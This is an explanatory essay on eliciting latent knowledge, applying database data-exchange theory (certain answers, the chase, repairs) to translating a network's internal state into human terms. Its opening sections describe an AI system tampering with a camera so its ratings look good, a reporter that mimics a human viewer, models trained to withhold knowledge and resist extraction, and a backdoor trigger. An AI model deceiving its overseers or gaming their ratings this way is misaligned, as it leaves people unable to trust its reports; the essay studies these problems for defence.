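# When a translation between a learned world model and human concepts gives trustworthy answers

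## The problem and the terms it needs

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what its internal model of the world contains, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described the problem in a December 2021 report. Part of the difficulty is translation. People ask about things like diamonds, cameras and thieves, but a system that has learned to predict the world from data may divide it up in ways that no person does. Any answer then depends on both the system's internal state and the translation of that state into human terms, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell what each contributed. Since the early 2000s, database researchers have studied the related problem of using data stored under one design to answer questions framed in another, and they have exact results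 about which answers can be trusted.

The usual illustration of ELK comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with sensors and actuators too intricate for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the vault camera's pictures so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted pictures, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted pictures rate best. The ratings depend only on how the pictures look, whether or not the diamond is actually there, so a plan that swaps it for a fake or puts a false picture in front of the lens scores as well as a plan that stops a thief.

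Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, with the word in quotation marks. Their argument for using it is modest. Suppose the thief hangs a screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the rip, something in its computation must have kept track of the theft. More cameras would help for a while, but a good enough plan could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

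To do so they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and turns it into answers. People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, and must hope that it also answers correctly on scenes they don't. An online essay, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, explains why the predictor and reporter are separate. A system trained only on questions people can already answer has no data from which to learn the answers to harder ones. The predictor learns from sensor data, which nobody has to label, so it can come to model more than its trainers do. The reporter should draw its answers from that model. If it instead works them out from the video, for instance by reproducing what a human viewer would conclude, it makes no use of the predictor's additional knowledge.

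The problem is still open. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) call it a key problem in AI safety and work on building models for testing elicitation methods. They train these models to withhold answers the overseer seems not to know, to resist attempts to extract them, and to retain the withheld knowledge. Retention matters because an elicitation method is hard to evaluate on a model that may have nothing to elicit.

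### What it takes to have a world model

All of this assumes that the network contains a world model, which accurate output does not establish. A lookup table could give every next position in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say that the table models the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test that examines the network's internals.

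Their opening illustration is a hypothetical network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. An observation function α turns the room into data X, the camera images, and the network computes a function f from X to motor commands Y. Now cut the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, takes X to a space Z of activations, the lists of numbers which that layer passes on, and the second part, f₂, takes Z to Y. A world model M is a simplified description of the room, here the robot's place on a floor plan, together with two maps. One, φ₁, goes straight from the world to the description. The other, g, reads the description off the activations. The network contains the world model M if

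φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Suppose we photograph the room, run the first part of the network on the photograph, and apply g to the activations. The result must be the position that a person who looked at the room would have marked on the plan. Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction, the condition would rule nothing out, because any g would yield some M.

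Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial successes. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M off the raw data X. Plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear picture of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not show that its world model is learned in this sense. A model is *emergent* if no simple function reads M off the output either. This excludes sentiment in a network whose task is to report sentiment. A model is *causal* if M predicts some varying aspect of the output, including under intervention. For example, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, researchers found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing its value at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing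 it at one made it write positive text. Real networks satisfy all these equations only approximately.

The definition favors what people can describe, which matters for the vault. Where the world has no exact mathematical description, the authors suggest taking φ₁ from the functions a person can describe, which puts M in human terms from the start. The test can then certify the part of a network's state that has a simple human reading, but it does not assess the rest, and the worry behind ELK is largely about the rest. So here *world model* means the whole internal representation from which a system predicts what it will observe, whether or not anyone can read it. The *machine state* is the content of that representation at one moment, for example the activations on one video.

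The map g is often a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one human concept from a network's activations. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and converts the result into a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The researchers recorded activations on short texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the average activations for the yes texts and the no texts as a direction. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, although none of the short texts contained the trigger.

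A verbalizer is a language model that does a similar job in sentences. It receives another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. One method, LatentQA, trains it on triples of an activation, a question and an answer. For example, the activation might come from a model that has just read an instruction to write with triumphant hubris, the question is how the assistant crafts its replies, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that information is recoverable from the activations, not that the network uses it, and that a verbalizer may reconstruct the input and guess its answer from that. Probes, verbalizers and the SmartVault's reporter are all *translators*, trained systems that apply a *mapping* from machine states to statements in human vocabulary.

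### The intended answer

What should a translator output? Christiano has given a formal version that adds questions and uncertainty to the picture. A human's world model has four parts, (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of trajectories, each a possible course of events: the thief enters, the alarm sounds, the diamond stays.
- P assigns a probability to each trajectory. It combines expectations about how things start out with expectations about how they develop.
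- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O gives, for each trajectory, the observation it would produce.

The machine has a world model of the same form, (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The observations are common to both, since human and machine watch the same video, but the machine's trajectories may consist of quite different stuff. A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over human trajectories, and returns a reply in ordinary language. The missing piece is a map c from S′ to S, which assigns to each machine trajectory the human trajectory it amounts to. With c in hand, the intended answer to q on seeing a video ω is

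Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. The condition O′(s′) = ω selects the machine trajectories s′ that would have produced the video ω. P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω) is the probability the machine assigns to each one given the video. The map c translates each trajectory into human concepts, keeping its probability, and Answer computes the reply from the result. Suppose the video shows a diamond, but the machine puts 95% probability on trajectories in which a certain lump of carbon leaves the building while a screen covers the lens. If c translates those trajectories to "stolen, camera covered", the intended answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" is "almost certainly not".

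Christiano and colleagues describe one fragment of such a map. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translation goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which human value covers that point. Most of c would be far less tidy. c also discards anything the human model cannot represent, and it is not given in advance. Christiano assumes that the human model is rich enough for an intended c to make sense. Much depends on that assumption, and it will not hold for every question.

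### Three ways for an answer to be wrong

If the reporter outputs "yes, the diamond is on the pedestal" and the owner should not have relied on that answer, there are three quite different explanations.

The reporter's answer can be untrustworthy for three reasons. The first is a *machine error*, where the predictor's state is wrong about the world and the reporter translates it faithfully. For example, the thief may have used a trick unlike anything in the training data, so that the state still has the diamond in its place. The second is a *mistranslation*, where the state registers the theft but the reporter outputs "yes" anyway. The third is an *unsettled question*, where the state doesn't determine an answer but the reporter must still output yes or no. If the owner asks whether the diamond still belongs to the museum, the state may contain nothing relevant, because ownership makes no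 difference to the pictures the predictor had to forecast. If the thief has sawn the stone in two and left one half, the state may fix the position of every fragment without determining whether "the diamond" is on the pedestal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) precisely distinguishes machine error from mistranslation. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if, given what the system observes, its own model of the world makes no other value more probable than y. A machine error is an honest answer that is false, and a mistranslation is a dishonest answer, which might be true by luck. The paper also proves that in suitable environments, if a system is capable enough and in a position to guess Y correctly, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Machine errors should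 therefore become rarer as predictors improve. The result gives no similar reason to expect better translation, and a better predictor might well use concepts less familiar to humans.

The theorem also requires the machine and the environment to share one set of variables, and every question to refer unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues ask what honesty would mean for a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's world model, but leave this to future work.

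An unsettled question is different from ordinary uncertainty. If the machine assigns a 50% probability to the thief having succeeded, "fifty-fifty" is a good translation of its state. When the question is unsettled, there is no such number to report, because one reasonable mapping might yield 90% and another 20%, with nothing in the state to favour either.

A *sound* translation returns only answers that the machine state guarantees. It removes mistranslations but not the machine's own errors, and it flags questions the machine state doesn't settle, which a less careful translator would answer anyway. People want more than this from an oracle, but it would be enough in the vault, where the predictor has the facts right.

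### Terms from databases

A database stores facts in tables. A *schema* specifies the tables' names and columns, for example Employee(name, salary). An *instance* is the schema filled with rows, and each row is a *fact*, such as Employee(Anne, 3000). A *query* is a question with a definite logical form. *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) uses this same table to show the range of questions a query can cover: what Anne earns, how many people earn less than she does, and whether any two salaries are equal.

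Often an organisation must move data from one schema into another that somebody else designed. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005), in *Data exchange*, gave this task its theory. Besides a source schema and a target schema there is a mapping, a finite set of rules under which a pattern in the source requires a pattern in the target. A rule for the vault might be

Removed(x) → ∃p TookAway(p, x)

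which means that if the source records the removal of x, the target must contain some p who took x away. Let the source hold the single fact Removed(diamond). A target instance in which Ann took the diamond obeys the rule. So does one in which Bob did, or in which both did. Each is a *solution*, a complete description in the target's terms that the mapping allows. Barceló, in *Logical Foundations of Relational Data Exchange*, works through a source of just two facts that has infinitely many solutions, and shows that one added constraint on the target can leave it with none. The vault could meet the same fate if the human vocabulary insists that a thing is in one place at a time and the rules put the diamond in two.

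Somebody took the diamond in every solution, but Ann took it in only some. Fagin and colleagues treat the answers that hold in all solutions, the *certain answers*, as the right ones. A procedure is sound if it returns only certain answers and *complete* if it returns all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a procedure that never answers is sound and one that returns every conceivable answer is complete.

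*A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites a proof that SQL, the standard database language, is neither sound nor complete in its treatment of missing values. For example, if Anne's salary is missing, a query for everyone who earns 3000 or does not earn 3000 omits her, although she qualifies whatever her salary is. If a table of parking permits has one row with the holder's name missing, a common way of writing the query for employees who hold no permit lists Anne, although the missing name may be hers.

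The correspondence with neural networks runs as follows.

| Data exchange | Reading a network | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Source database | Machine state | The predictor's activations on one video and plan |
| Target schema | Human vocabulary | Diamond, pedestal, thief, camera |
| Mapping rules | Translator | The reporter |
| Solution | A full human description that the mapping allows | "Ann took it and covered the lens" |
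| Query | A question in human vocabulary | "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" |

This is an analogy, and no published theorem supports it. It is inexact in at least two ways. First, a fact is either in a table or not, whereas activations are continuous, so a probe's output of 0.37 becomes a fact only when someone picks a threshold. Second, the database theorems assume that rules hold without exception. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to accept readings that merely do much better than chance as evidence for a world model, but such readings don't meet the theorems' assumption.

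The mappings also differ, more seriously, in where they come from. In data exchange, a target instance is correct because it obeys the rules that specify the mapping. Software may suggest these rules, as the IBM tool Clio did for Fagin and colleagues, but they are then fixed premises of the theory. A network's translator is inferred from examples, so it can be wrong.

The rule about removals also differs in form from the map c and an ordinary probe. The rule leaves open who the thief was, while the map and the probe each return exactly one result for each machine state. Taken alone, such a translator has one solution, so everything it outputs is trivially "certain". Certainty is informative only if there are alternatives to compare, and the natural set of alternatives is all the mappings that fit the available evidence equally well. An answer that changes from one of those mappings to another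 is an *artifact* of the choice between them. Comparing mappings in this way extends the database theory and does not follow from it.

A limited literature search found no work that applies certain answers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. The closest work treats the network itself as data to query. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, treats a neural network as a weighted graph and examines first-order logic with summation, and a recursive extension of it, as languages for querying such graphs. *Query languages for neural networks* lists explanation, verification and interpretability among the applications, along with searching a repository for old, undocumented models. *SQL4NN* (2025) also treats models as data to validate and query, and cites earlier symbolic languages for interpretability by Arenas and colleagues. Such queries concern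 the network's own weights, inputs and outputs and involve no second vocabulary, so the problem of many permitted translations does not arise.

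## Certain answers: what every permitted reading agrees on

If the rules linking a machine's state to human vocabulary are correct, database theory gives an exact account of which human statements must be true, given the state and the rules. Whether anyone could establish that the rules are correct for a neural network is a separate problem. Even correct rules can leave much undecided, as the rule about removals did.

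A small invented example will do for the whole argument. The theorems below are published results about tables, and applying them to a network's state remains an analogy. Say that someone has read four facts off the SmartVault predictor:

Glints(o17), Tracks(o17, vault), AlarmOn(vault), AlarmOn(lobby)

Here o17 is the machine's label for something it follows from frame to frame. Glints holds of objects that scatter light in a particular way, Tracks links an object to the region where the machine places it, and AlarmOn marks regions with a live alarm. The human vocabulary has the relations Diamond(x), In(x, y) and Guard(p, y), and two rules connect the two sides:

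Glints(x) ∧ Tracks(x, y) → Diamond(x) ∧ In(x, y)

AlarmOn(y) → ∃p Guard(p, y)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there is". The glint rule is that if something glints and the machine tracks it to a place, it is a diamond in that place. The alarm rule is that wherever an alarm is on, somebody stands guard.

### Solutions and the definition

Both rules are *source-to-target dependencies*, whose general form is

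∀x (φ(x) → ∃y ψ(x, y))

where φ is a list of source facts joined by "and", ψ is a list of target facts joined by "and", and x and y may each stand for several variables. The human side can also have constraints of its own. Fagin and colleagues allow two kinds. A tuple-generating dependency has the form just given, with both sides in the target vocabulary, for example "every guard has a supervisor". An equality-generating dependency requires two values to be the same, for example "if a thing is in y and in z, then y = z". The vault has neither kind yet. A *solution* for a source instance I is a finite target instance J such that I and J together satisfy all the source-to-target dependencies and J satisfies all the target's own constraints.

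The four facts have many solutions. In one, o17 is a diamond in the vault, Ann guards the vault and Bob guards the lobby. In another, Ann guards both. A third has a second diamond in the lobby, since the rules allow extra facts. In a fourth, o17 guards the vault, because no rule requires guards to be people. Common sense would reject that solution, but it can't narrow the set of solutions unless someone writes it down as a rule.

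Write q(J) for the answers to a query q on a solution J. The certain answers are the ones that all solutions share:

certain(q, I) = ⋂ { q(J) : J is a solution for I }

Only values that occur in the source can appear in answers, singly or in tuples. For a yes-or-no query, certain(q, I) is true if q is true in every solution, and false if q fails in at least one. "False" therefore means "not certainly true" rather than "no". For example, the result for "Does Ann guard the vault?" is false because Bob guards it instead in some solutions, although Ann may well be the guard.

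The idea is older than data exchange. Libkin (2015), in *How to Define Certain Answers*, traces it to papers by Grant in 1977 and Lipski in 1979 on databases with missing entries. Such a database represents a set of complete ones, one for each way of filling the gaps, and an answer is certain if it is the same in all of them. In 1984 Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, required a method of answering to be both sound (they called it "safe") and complete. Fagin and colleagues adopted the definition by treating the solutions as the possible complete databases. One benefit they point out is that the meaning of a query doesn't depend on which solution a system stores.

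### One solution that stands for all of them

The definition is no recipe, since it asks for an intersection over infinitely many solutions. The way round this is to build a single solution that contains only what the rules force. The procedure for doing so is the *chase*, which goes back to the late 1970s, according to *About the Multi-Head Linear Restricted Chase Termination* (2025). One starts with the source facts and an empty target, looks for a rule whose left side has a match while its right side does not, and adds the missing facts. Where the rule requires something without identifying it, one puts in a fresh null. For the vault this takes three steps:

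1. The glint rule matches with x = o17 and y = vault. The target contains neither Diamond(o17) nor In(o17, vault), so the chase adds both.
2. The alarm rule matches with y = vault. The target has no guard for the vault yet, so the chase adds Guard(N1, vault), where N1 is a null.
3. The alarm rule also matches with y = lobby, and the chase adds Guard(N2, lobby). The null has to be a new one, because the rules give no reason to think that the same person guards both places.

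No rule now has an unmet requirement, so the chase stops. Call the result J*:

J* = { Diamond(o17), In(o17, vault), Guard(N1, vault), Guard(N2, lobby) }

Labels on nulls preserve information that a single mark for "unknown" would lose. Imieliński and Lipski give a timetable on which x teaches the databases course on Monday and again on Thursday. A reader cannot tell who x is, but can conclude that the same person teaches on both days. Imieliński and Lipski also prove that tables restricted to a single mark for "unknown" cannot correctly support queries that both match up rows and drop columns.

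Homomorphisms relate J* to the other solutions. A *homomorphism* from one instance to another is a function h on values that leaves constants such as o17, vault and Ann unchanged, can map a null to any value, and turns each fact of the first instance into a fact of the second. If R(a, b) is in the first, then R(h(a), h(b)) must be in the second. Mapping N1 to Ann and N2 to Bob takes J* into the solution where they guard one place each. Mapping both nulls to Ann takes it into the solution where she guards both. A solution with a homomorphism into every solution is called a *universal solution*.

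Leaving out names is not enough to make a solution universal. If we replace N2 with N1 in J*, the same unnamed person guards the vault and the lobby. The result still obeys the rules, but it has no homomorphism into the solution with Ann and Bob, because N1 would have to map to both Ann and Bob. It assumes that one person guards both places, which neither the state nor the rules support.

Fagin and colleagues prove that whenever the chase finishes without failing, its result is universal. They take any solution J′ and build a map into it, following the chase step by step. At the start the target is empty, so there is nothing to map. Suppose that everything built so far maps into J′, and the alarm rule applies to the vault. J′ also satisfies the alarm rule, so it contains some guard of the vault, and we can map N1 to that guard. The same reasoning covers every rule that adds facts. If an equality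 rule merges two values, J′ satisfies that rule too, so the map must already send both to the same value. When the chase ends, the whole result maps into J′.

*The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) has since given a machine-checked proof for rules that add facts, including rules with alternatives on the right side. The work is about 19,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

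The order of the steps can change the result, though harmlessly. Suppose a badge reader supplies the fact Badge(Ann, vault), and a third rule turns badge facts into guard facts. If the badge rule runs first, the vault already has a guard, so the alarm rule adds nothing for it. If the alarm rule runs first, the target ends up with both Guard(N1, vault) and Guard(Ann, vault). The extra fact is redundant because N1 can be mapped to Ann, and both results are universal. Barceló describes the smallest universal solution, the *core*, which is unique up to the naming of nulls.

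### Putting questions to it

We can answer a question from J* by treating each null as an ordinary value different from all others, evaluating the query, and discarding any answer that contains a null. The first two steps are called *naive evaluation*. A standard database engine can do them, as *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) observes.

| Question | Logical form | Result on J* | Certain answer |
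|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a diamond in the vault? | ∃x (Diamond(x) ∧ In(x, vault)) | True, with x = o17 | Yes |
| Does someone guard the vault? | ∃p Guard(p, vault) | True, with p = N1 | Yes |
| Which places have a guard? | ∃p Guard(p, y) | Vault, lobby | Vault, lobby |
| Who guards the vault? | Guard(p, vault) | N1 | None |
| Does one person guard both places? | ∃p (Guard(p, vault) ∧ Guard(p, lobby)) | False | Not guaranteed |

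The null N1 shows that somebody guards the vault, but it is not a name, so "Who guards the vault?" has no certain answer. A reporter that replied "Ann" would be adding information the state does not contain.

The shortcut is correct for every question built from "and", "or" and "there is". These are called *unions of conjunctive queries*. A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by "and", with "there is" in front of some of the variables, and a union joins several such lists with "or". Fagin and colleagues give a short proof. Let J be a universal solution and let t be an answer made up of constants.

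If t is certain, it is an answer on every solution, including J, so evaluating the query on J returns t. The last step keeps t because t contains no nulls.

Conversely, suppose that evaluating the query on J returns t. Then one of the alternatives in the query has a match in J, meaning a choice of values for its variables that turns each condition into a fact of J. Take any other solution J′ and a homomorphism h from J to J′. Applying h to the values in the match gives a match in J′, because h maps facts of J to facts of J′. Since h leaves constants unchanged, the answer is still t. This holds for every solution J′, so t is certain.

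Answers with nulls must be discarded because, in the last step of that proof, h may turn N1 into Ann in one solution and into Bob in another. The questions also cannot use "different" or "not", because that step does not cover them. A homomorphism keeps facts, but it can send two nulls to the same person, so "different" may no longer hold. J′ may also contain facts that J lacks, so "not" may no longer hold either.

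Only universal solutions have this property. Suppose that J gives the right certain answers to all conjunctive queries. We can turn J into a question by replacing each null with "there is". For J*, the question would be whether o17 is a diamond and is in the vault, and there is someone who guards the vault and someone who guards the lobby. The question is true on J, so by assumption it is true in every solution J′. The values that make it true in J′ give a homomorphism from J to J′, so J is universal. A system that stored a non-universal solution would therefore get some conjunctive query wrong. For example, the version with one unnamed guard would wrongly give "yes" when asked whether one person guards both places.

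Imieliński and Lipski had already proved naive evaluation correct for such queries on tables with labelled nulls, but they assumed an unlimited supply of possible values. That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the vault's roster has only two names, Ann and Bob. The answer to "Is Ann or Bob guarding the vault?" is then certainly yes, but naive evaluation does not return yes because J* contains neither Guard(Ann, vault) nor Guard(Bob, vault). Without the assumption, the answers the method returns are still correct, but it may miss some. Human vocabulary has many short closed lists, such as staff, weekdays, or on and off, so a translator that worked this way would sometimes fail to give an answer that was available.

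Discarding rows with nulls can also lose information that is certain. If someone requests a list of guards with the places they guard, the certain answer is an empty list, because both rows of J* contain a null. Libkin objects to this. For example, if a query asks for the whole of a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, unknown), the only certain answer is (1, 2), although some row certainly begins with 3. Libkin proposes returning the most informative description that is no more informative than the answer in any possible world. For this table, if further rows may exist, that description is the whole table, including the null. For the vault example, it is "someone guards the vault and someone guards the lobby". This is clearly better than an empty list for a person questioning an AI system, and it is no riskier as long as the reply makes clear that the guards are placeholders.

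### When the chase ends

The vault chase had to stop because its rules match only source facts, which never change. Each rule applies at most once per match, and with n source facts a rule with two conditions has at most n² matches. A chase may never stop if the human vocabulary has its own rules that trigger one another. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, every manager of a department is an employee, every employee belongs to a department, and every department has a manager. Start with the computer science department, whose manager is Mary. Her employee number is unknown, so the chase represents it with a null, M. M must belong to some department, so the chase adds another null, D. D must have a manager, who is an employee and must belong to a department, so the chase keeps adding nulls forever.

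Finite solutions exist, including one in which Mary works in the department she manages. But the rules don't require this, and no finite solution is universal. If the rules did require managers to work in the departments they manage, the chase would stop and this solution would be universal.

A check on the rules alone can exclude endless chases. The check uses a graph with a node for every column of every target table. Wherever a rule copies a value from a column on its left side to a column on its right, an ordinary arrow runs from the first column to the second. A special arrow runs from the same left-hand column to every column in which the rule creates a null. The rules are *weakly acyclic* if no loop of arrows includes a special one. A null in one column can then never lead to a new null in that same column.

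Fagin and colleagues prove that if the rules are weakly acyclic, the number of chase steps is at most polynomial in the size of the source, even when any equality rules are added. They prove this by bounding the number of values that can appear in each column. A column never receives new nulls if no path with a special arrow leads to it. Columns one special arrow further on receive at most polynomially many, since each new null there comes from a combination of values in earlier columns. The same argument applies at each later level, and the number of levels depends only on the rules. So polynomial time is enough to decide whether a solution exists, build a universal solution if one does, and find the certain answers to any union of conjunctive queries.

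The bound holds when the mapping is fixed and only the source grows. Barceló reports that if the mapping's rules also count as input, deciding whether a solution exists can take exponential time, even when the target has only equality constraints. This could matter for neural networks because a mapping might need a rule for every concept people want to ask about.

When the rules are not weakly acyclic, no algorithm can decide in general whether a chase will end, and Barceló cites a particular mapping for which no algorithm can decide whether a given source has a solution. The chase described above adds a null only where no existing value will do. *Restricted Chase Termination* (2025) notes that a chase of this kind can stop under one order of steps and run forever under another.

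One published paper falsely claimed that a program could confirm termination in every case where it holds. Gerlach gives this mistake as a reason for having computers check such proofs. *Restricted Chase Termination* suggests that the claim probably relied on running every order of applying the rules in parallel and waiting for all of them to finish. A proper chase must be fair, meaning that it may not put off an applicable rule forever, but this procedure also waits for unfair sequences.

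### When no solution exists

Now add the constraint that a thing is in one place at a time:

In(x, y) ∧ In(x, z) → y = z

Suppose the machine state contains a fifth fact, Tracks(o17, lobby), perhaps because the object is in a doorway or part of the state lags behind the rest. The glint rule now applies twice, so the target contains both In(o17, vault) and In(o17, lobby). The constraint then requires vault = lobby.

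The chase fails here because vault and lobby are both constants. If one of them were a null, the chase would replace it with the other and continue, which often helps. Suppose that the alarm rule also gave each guard a key, that only one person may guard a place, and that the badge reader records Ann in the vault. The chase would then replace the null N1 with Ann, making it certain that Ann has a key.

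If the chase fails, there is no solution. Suppose there were one, J′. Everything the chase built before it failed would map into J′ by some homomorphism h. J′ satisfies the constraint, so h(vault) = h(lobby). But h maps every constant to itself, so vault and lobby would be the same constant, and they are not.

With no solutions left, the definition of certain answers absurdly makes every yes-or-no query certain, because a query is certain if it is true in every solution and there is none in which it could be false. "Is there a diamond in the vault?" is certain, and so is "Does o17 guard the lobby?". A translator that followed the definition exactly would answer yes to every such question and still count as sound. Barceló's procedure avoids this by first checking whether a solution exists and, if none does, declaring the source inconsistent with the mapping. That warning is useful, but one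 conflict over one object then blocks every question, including questions about the guards, who have nothing to do with o17's location.

ten Cate, Halpert and Kolaitis (2015), in *Exchange-Repairs*, propose a way to keep the unaffected answers. A *source repair* of I is a subset I′ of its facts that has a solution, but would have none if one put back any of the deleted facts. An answer is *XR-certain* (short for exchange-repair certain) if it holds in every solution of every repair:

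XR-certain(q, I) = ⋂ { q(J′) : J′ is a solution for some source repair of I }

When I has a solution, its only repair is I itself, and the definition gives the ordinary certain answers. When I has no solution, a repair still exists for mappings of the kind considered here, because in the worst case we can delete everything. Adding facts to the source never helps, because an extra fact can only create more requirements.

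Deleting one of the clashing facts in the target can leave behind other facts that came from the same source fact, as an example from ten Cate and colleagues shows. Peter has two tasks in the software department and one in the executive department, but nobody may belong to more than one department. A rule turns each assignment into two target facts, one about Peter's department and one about his task. Repairing the target can put Peter in the executive department while he still does tasks that he had only as a member of the software department. A query for the people Peter works for then returns everyone with a stake in any of the three tasks. Repairing the source instead removes an assignment along with everything that followed from it. One repair keeps the software tasks and the other keeps the executive task. Only "the Bobs" have a stake in the work under both repairs, so they are the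 only certain answer.

The vault has three repairs. Deleting Tracks(o17, lobby) leaves a diamond in the vault, and deleting Tracks(o17, vault) leaves one in the lobby. Deleting Glints(o17) stops the glint rule from applying, so both Tracks facts can stay and nothing requires a diamond anywhere. All three repairs keep the alarm facts, so it remains certain that someone guards the vault and someone guards the lobby. It is no longer certain that there is a diamond in the vault or, because of the third repair, that there is one in either the vault or the lobby. Someone with independent grounds for trusting Glints could forbid its deletion, which would make it certain again that there is a diamond in one of the two places, but this rule would be an addition to the definition, which treats all source facts alike.

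XR-certain answers carry a weaker guarantee than ordinary certain answers. An ordinary certain answer follows from the state and the rules, while an XR-certain answer follows only if the state contains no errors beyond those needed to explain the conflict. That assumption may be optimistic for a network, because a fault that makes the predictor track one object to two places could also have corrupted its alarm facts. Those facts would still survive every repair because they contradict nothing.

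The computation is harder as well. With weakly acyclic rules, one can check a single repair in polynomial time by running the chase to confirm that the subset has a solution, then putting back each deleted fact in turn and confirming that the chase fails. But if ten objects each had o17's conflict, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 repairs. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that even for one fixed mapping and one fixed conjunctive query, deciding whether an answer is XR-certain is coNP-complete. One repair in which an answer fails is enough to refute it, and such a repair can be checked quickly once found, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always establish that none exists. The query in their proof tests whether any value appears in both of two tables, each with its own conflicts, so one cannot settle the conflicts separately. For the general case, they translate the problem into a disjunctive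 logic program, for which general-purpose solvers exist.

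## Questions with "not", "only" and "different"

The vault's universal solution J* answers questions built from "and", "or" and "there is" correctly. Now put two questions of another form to it. "Do different people guard the vault and the lobby?" is

∃p ∃r (Guard(p, vault) ∧ Guard(r, lobby) ∧ p ≠ r)

and "Is the lobby free of diamonds?" is

¬∃x (Diamond(x) ∧ In(x, lobby))

Naive evaluation returns "true" both times, but neither answer is certain. It treats the guards as different people because J* uses different nulls for them, N1 for the vault's guard and N2 for the lobby's. It also concludes that the lobby has no diamond because J* lists only one diamond, o17, and puts it in the vault. Among the solutions already described for this machine state, however, Ann guards both places in one, and the lobby contains a second diamond in another.

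### Open and closed worlds

A birdwatcher's list of sightings leaves open which other birds were in the wood. A railway, by contrast, publishes its timetable so that passengers can conclude that an unlisted train doesn't run. To read a database like the list of sightings is to make the *open-world assumption*: the listed facts hold, and others may hold too. To read it like the timetable is to make the *closed-world assumption*: only the listed facts hold, and the sole uncertainty is what the nulls stand for. More exactly, let a *valuation* v replace every null with a constant, where two nulls may get the same one. A database D then stands for these complete databases:

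- closed world: every v(D)
- open world: every v(D), with or without further facts

Certain answers as Fagin and colleagues define them are open-world, because a solution may contain more than the rules require.

| Question | Naive evaluation on J* | Certain in an open world? | Certain in a closed world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do different people guard the vault and the lobby? | True | No | No |
| Is the lobby free of diamonds? | True | No | Yes |
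| Is every diamond in the vault? | True | No | Yes |
| Does the vault have exactly one guard? | True | No | Yes |

Closing the world doesn't help with the two guards, since a valuation can map both N1 and N2 to Ann. It does justify the answer about the lobby, but that doesn't show that naive evaluation is reliable for such questions. Suppose a motion sensor added the fact In(N3, lobby), meaning that something unidentified is in the lobby. Naive evaluation would still return "true", because N3 is not on the list of diamonds. But N3 might stand for o17, unless a rule confines each thing to one place.

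In an open world where the human vocabulary has no constraints of its own, a mapping that guarantees a yes to a yes-or-no question on one state can never guarantee a no to the same question on another. Suppose one machine state made it certain that the lobby contains a diamond, and another made it certain that the lobby contains none. If we pool the facts from a solution for each state, the result still satisfies the source-to-target rules for both states, so it is a solution for both. The lobby would then have to both contain a diamond and not contain one, which is impossible. The same argument works for any yes-or-no question. Libkin (2006), in *Data Exchange and Incomplete Information*, counts this among the known anomalies of certain answers.

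Constraints on the human side can supply some of the missing negatives. If a thing can be in only one place, then In(o17, vault) makes it certain that o17 is not in the lobby. The constraint does not rule out another diamond in the lobby.

### Which solutions should count

Libkin's paper shows that running a query on the target can fail to give its certain answers even under the simplest mapping, which copies every source table into the target unchanged. Some first-order queries, which may use "not" and "for all" as well as the other connectives, have certain answers that no first-order query can compute under this mapping. *Querying Data Exchange Settings Beyond Positive Queries* (Calautti, Greco and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how the problem arises with a small example. The source lists order 1 as paid and order 2 as unpaid. The mapping copies all orders into one table and the paid ones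 into another. The question "Which orders are unpaid?" then has no certain answer, because a solution may add that order 2 is paid.

Libkin blames two oversights. The standard definition treats each solution as if it were a complete table, although solutions contain nulls and database theory already had methods for them. It also takes no account of the difference between open and closed worlds. Libkin prefers a closed world, on the ground that answers should depend on the data that the rules moved and not on data that somebody may add later. The solutions that count under this proposal, *CWA-solutions*, meet three conditions:

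- The source and the rules justify every null.
- No single justification produces two nulls.
- Nothing is true in the solution merely because someone equated two nulls without a reason.

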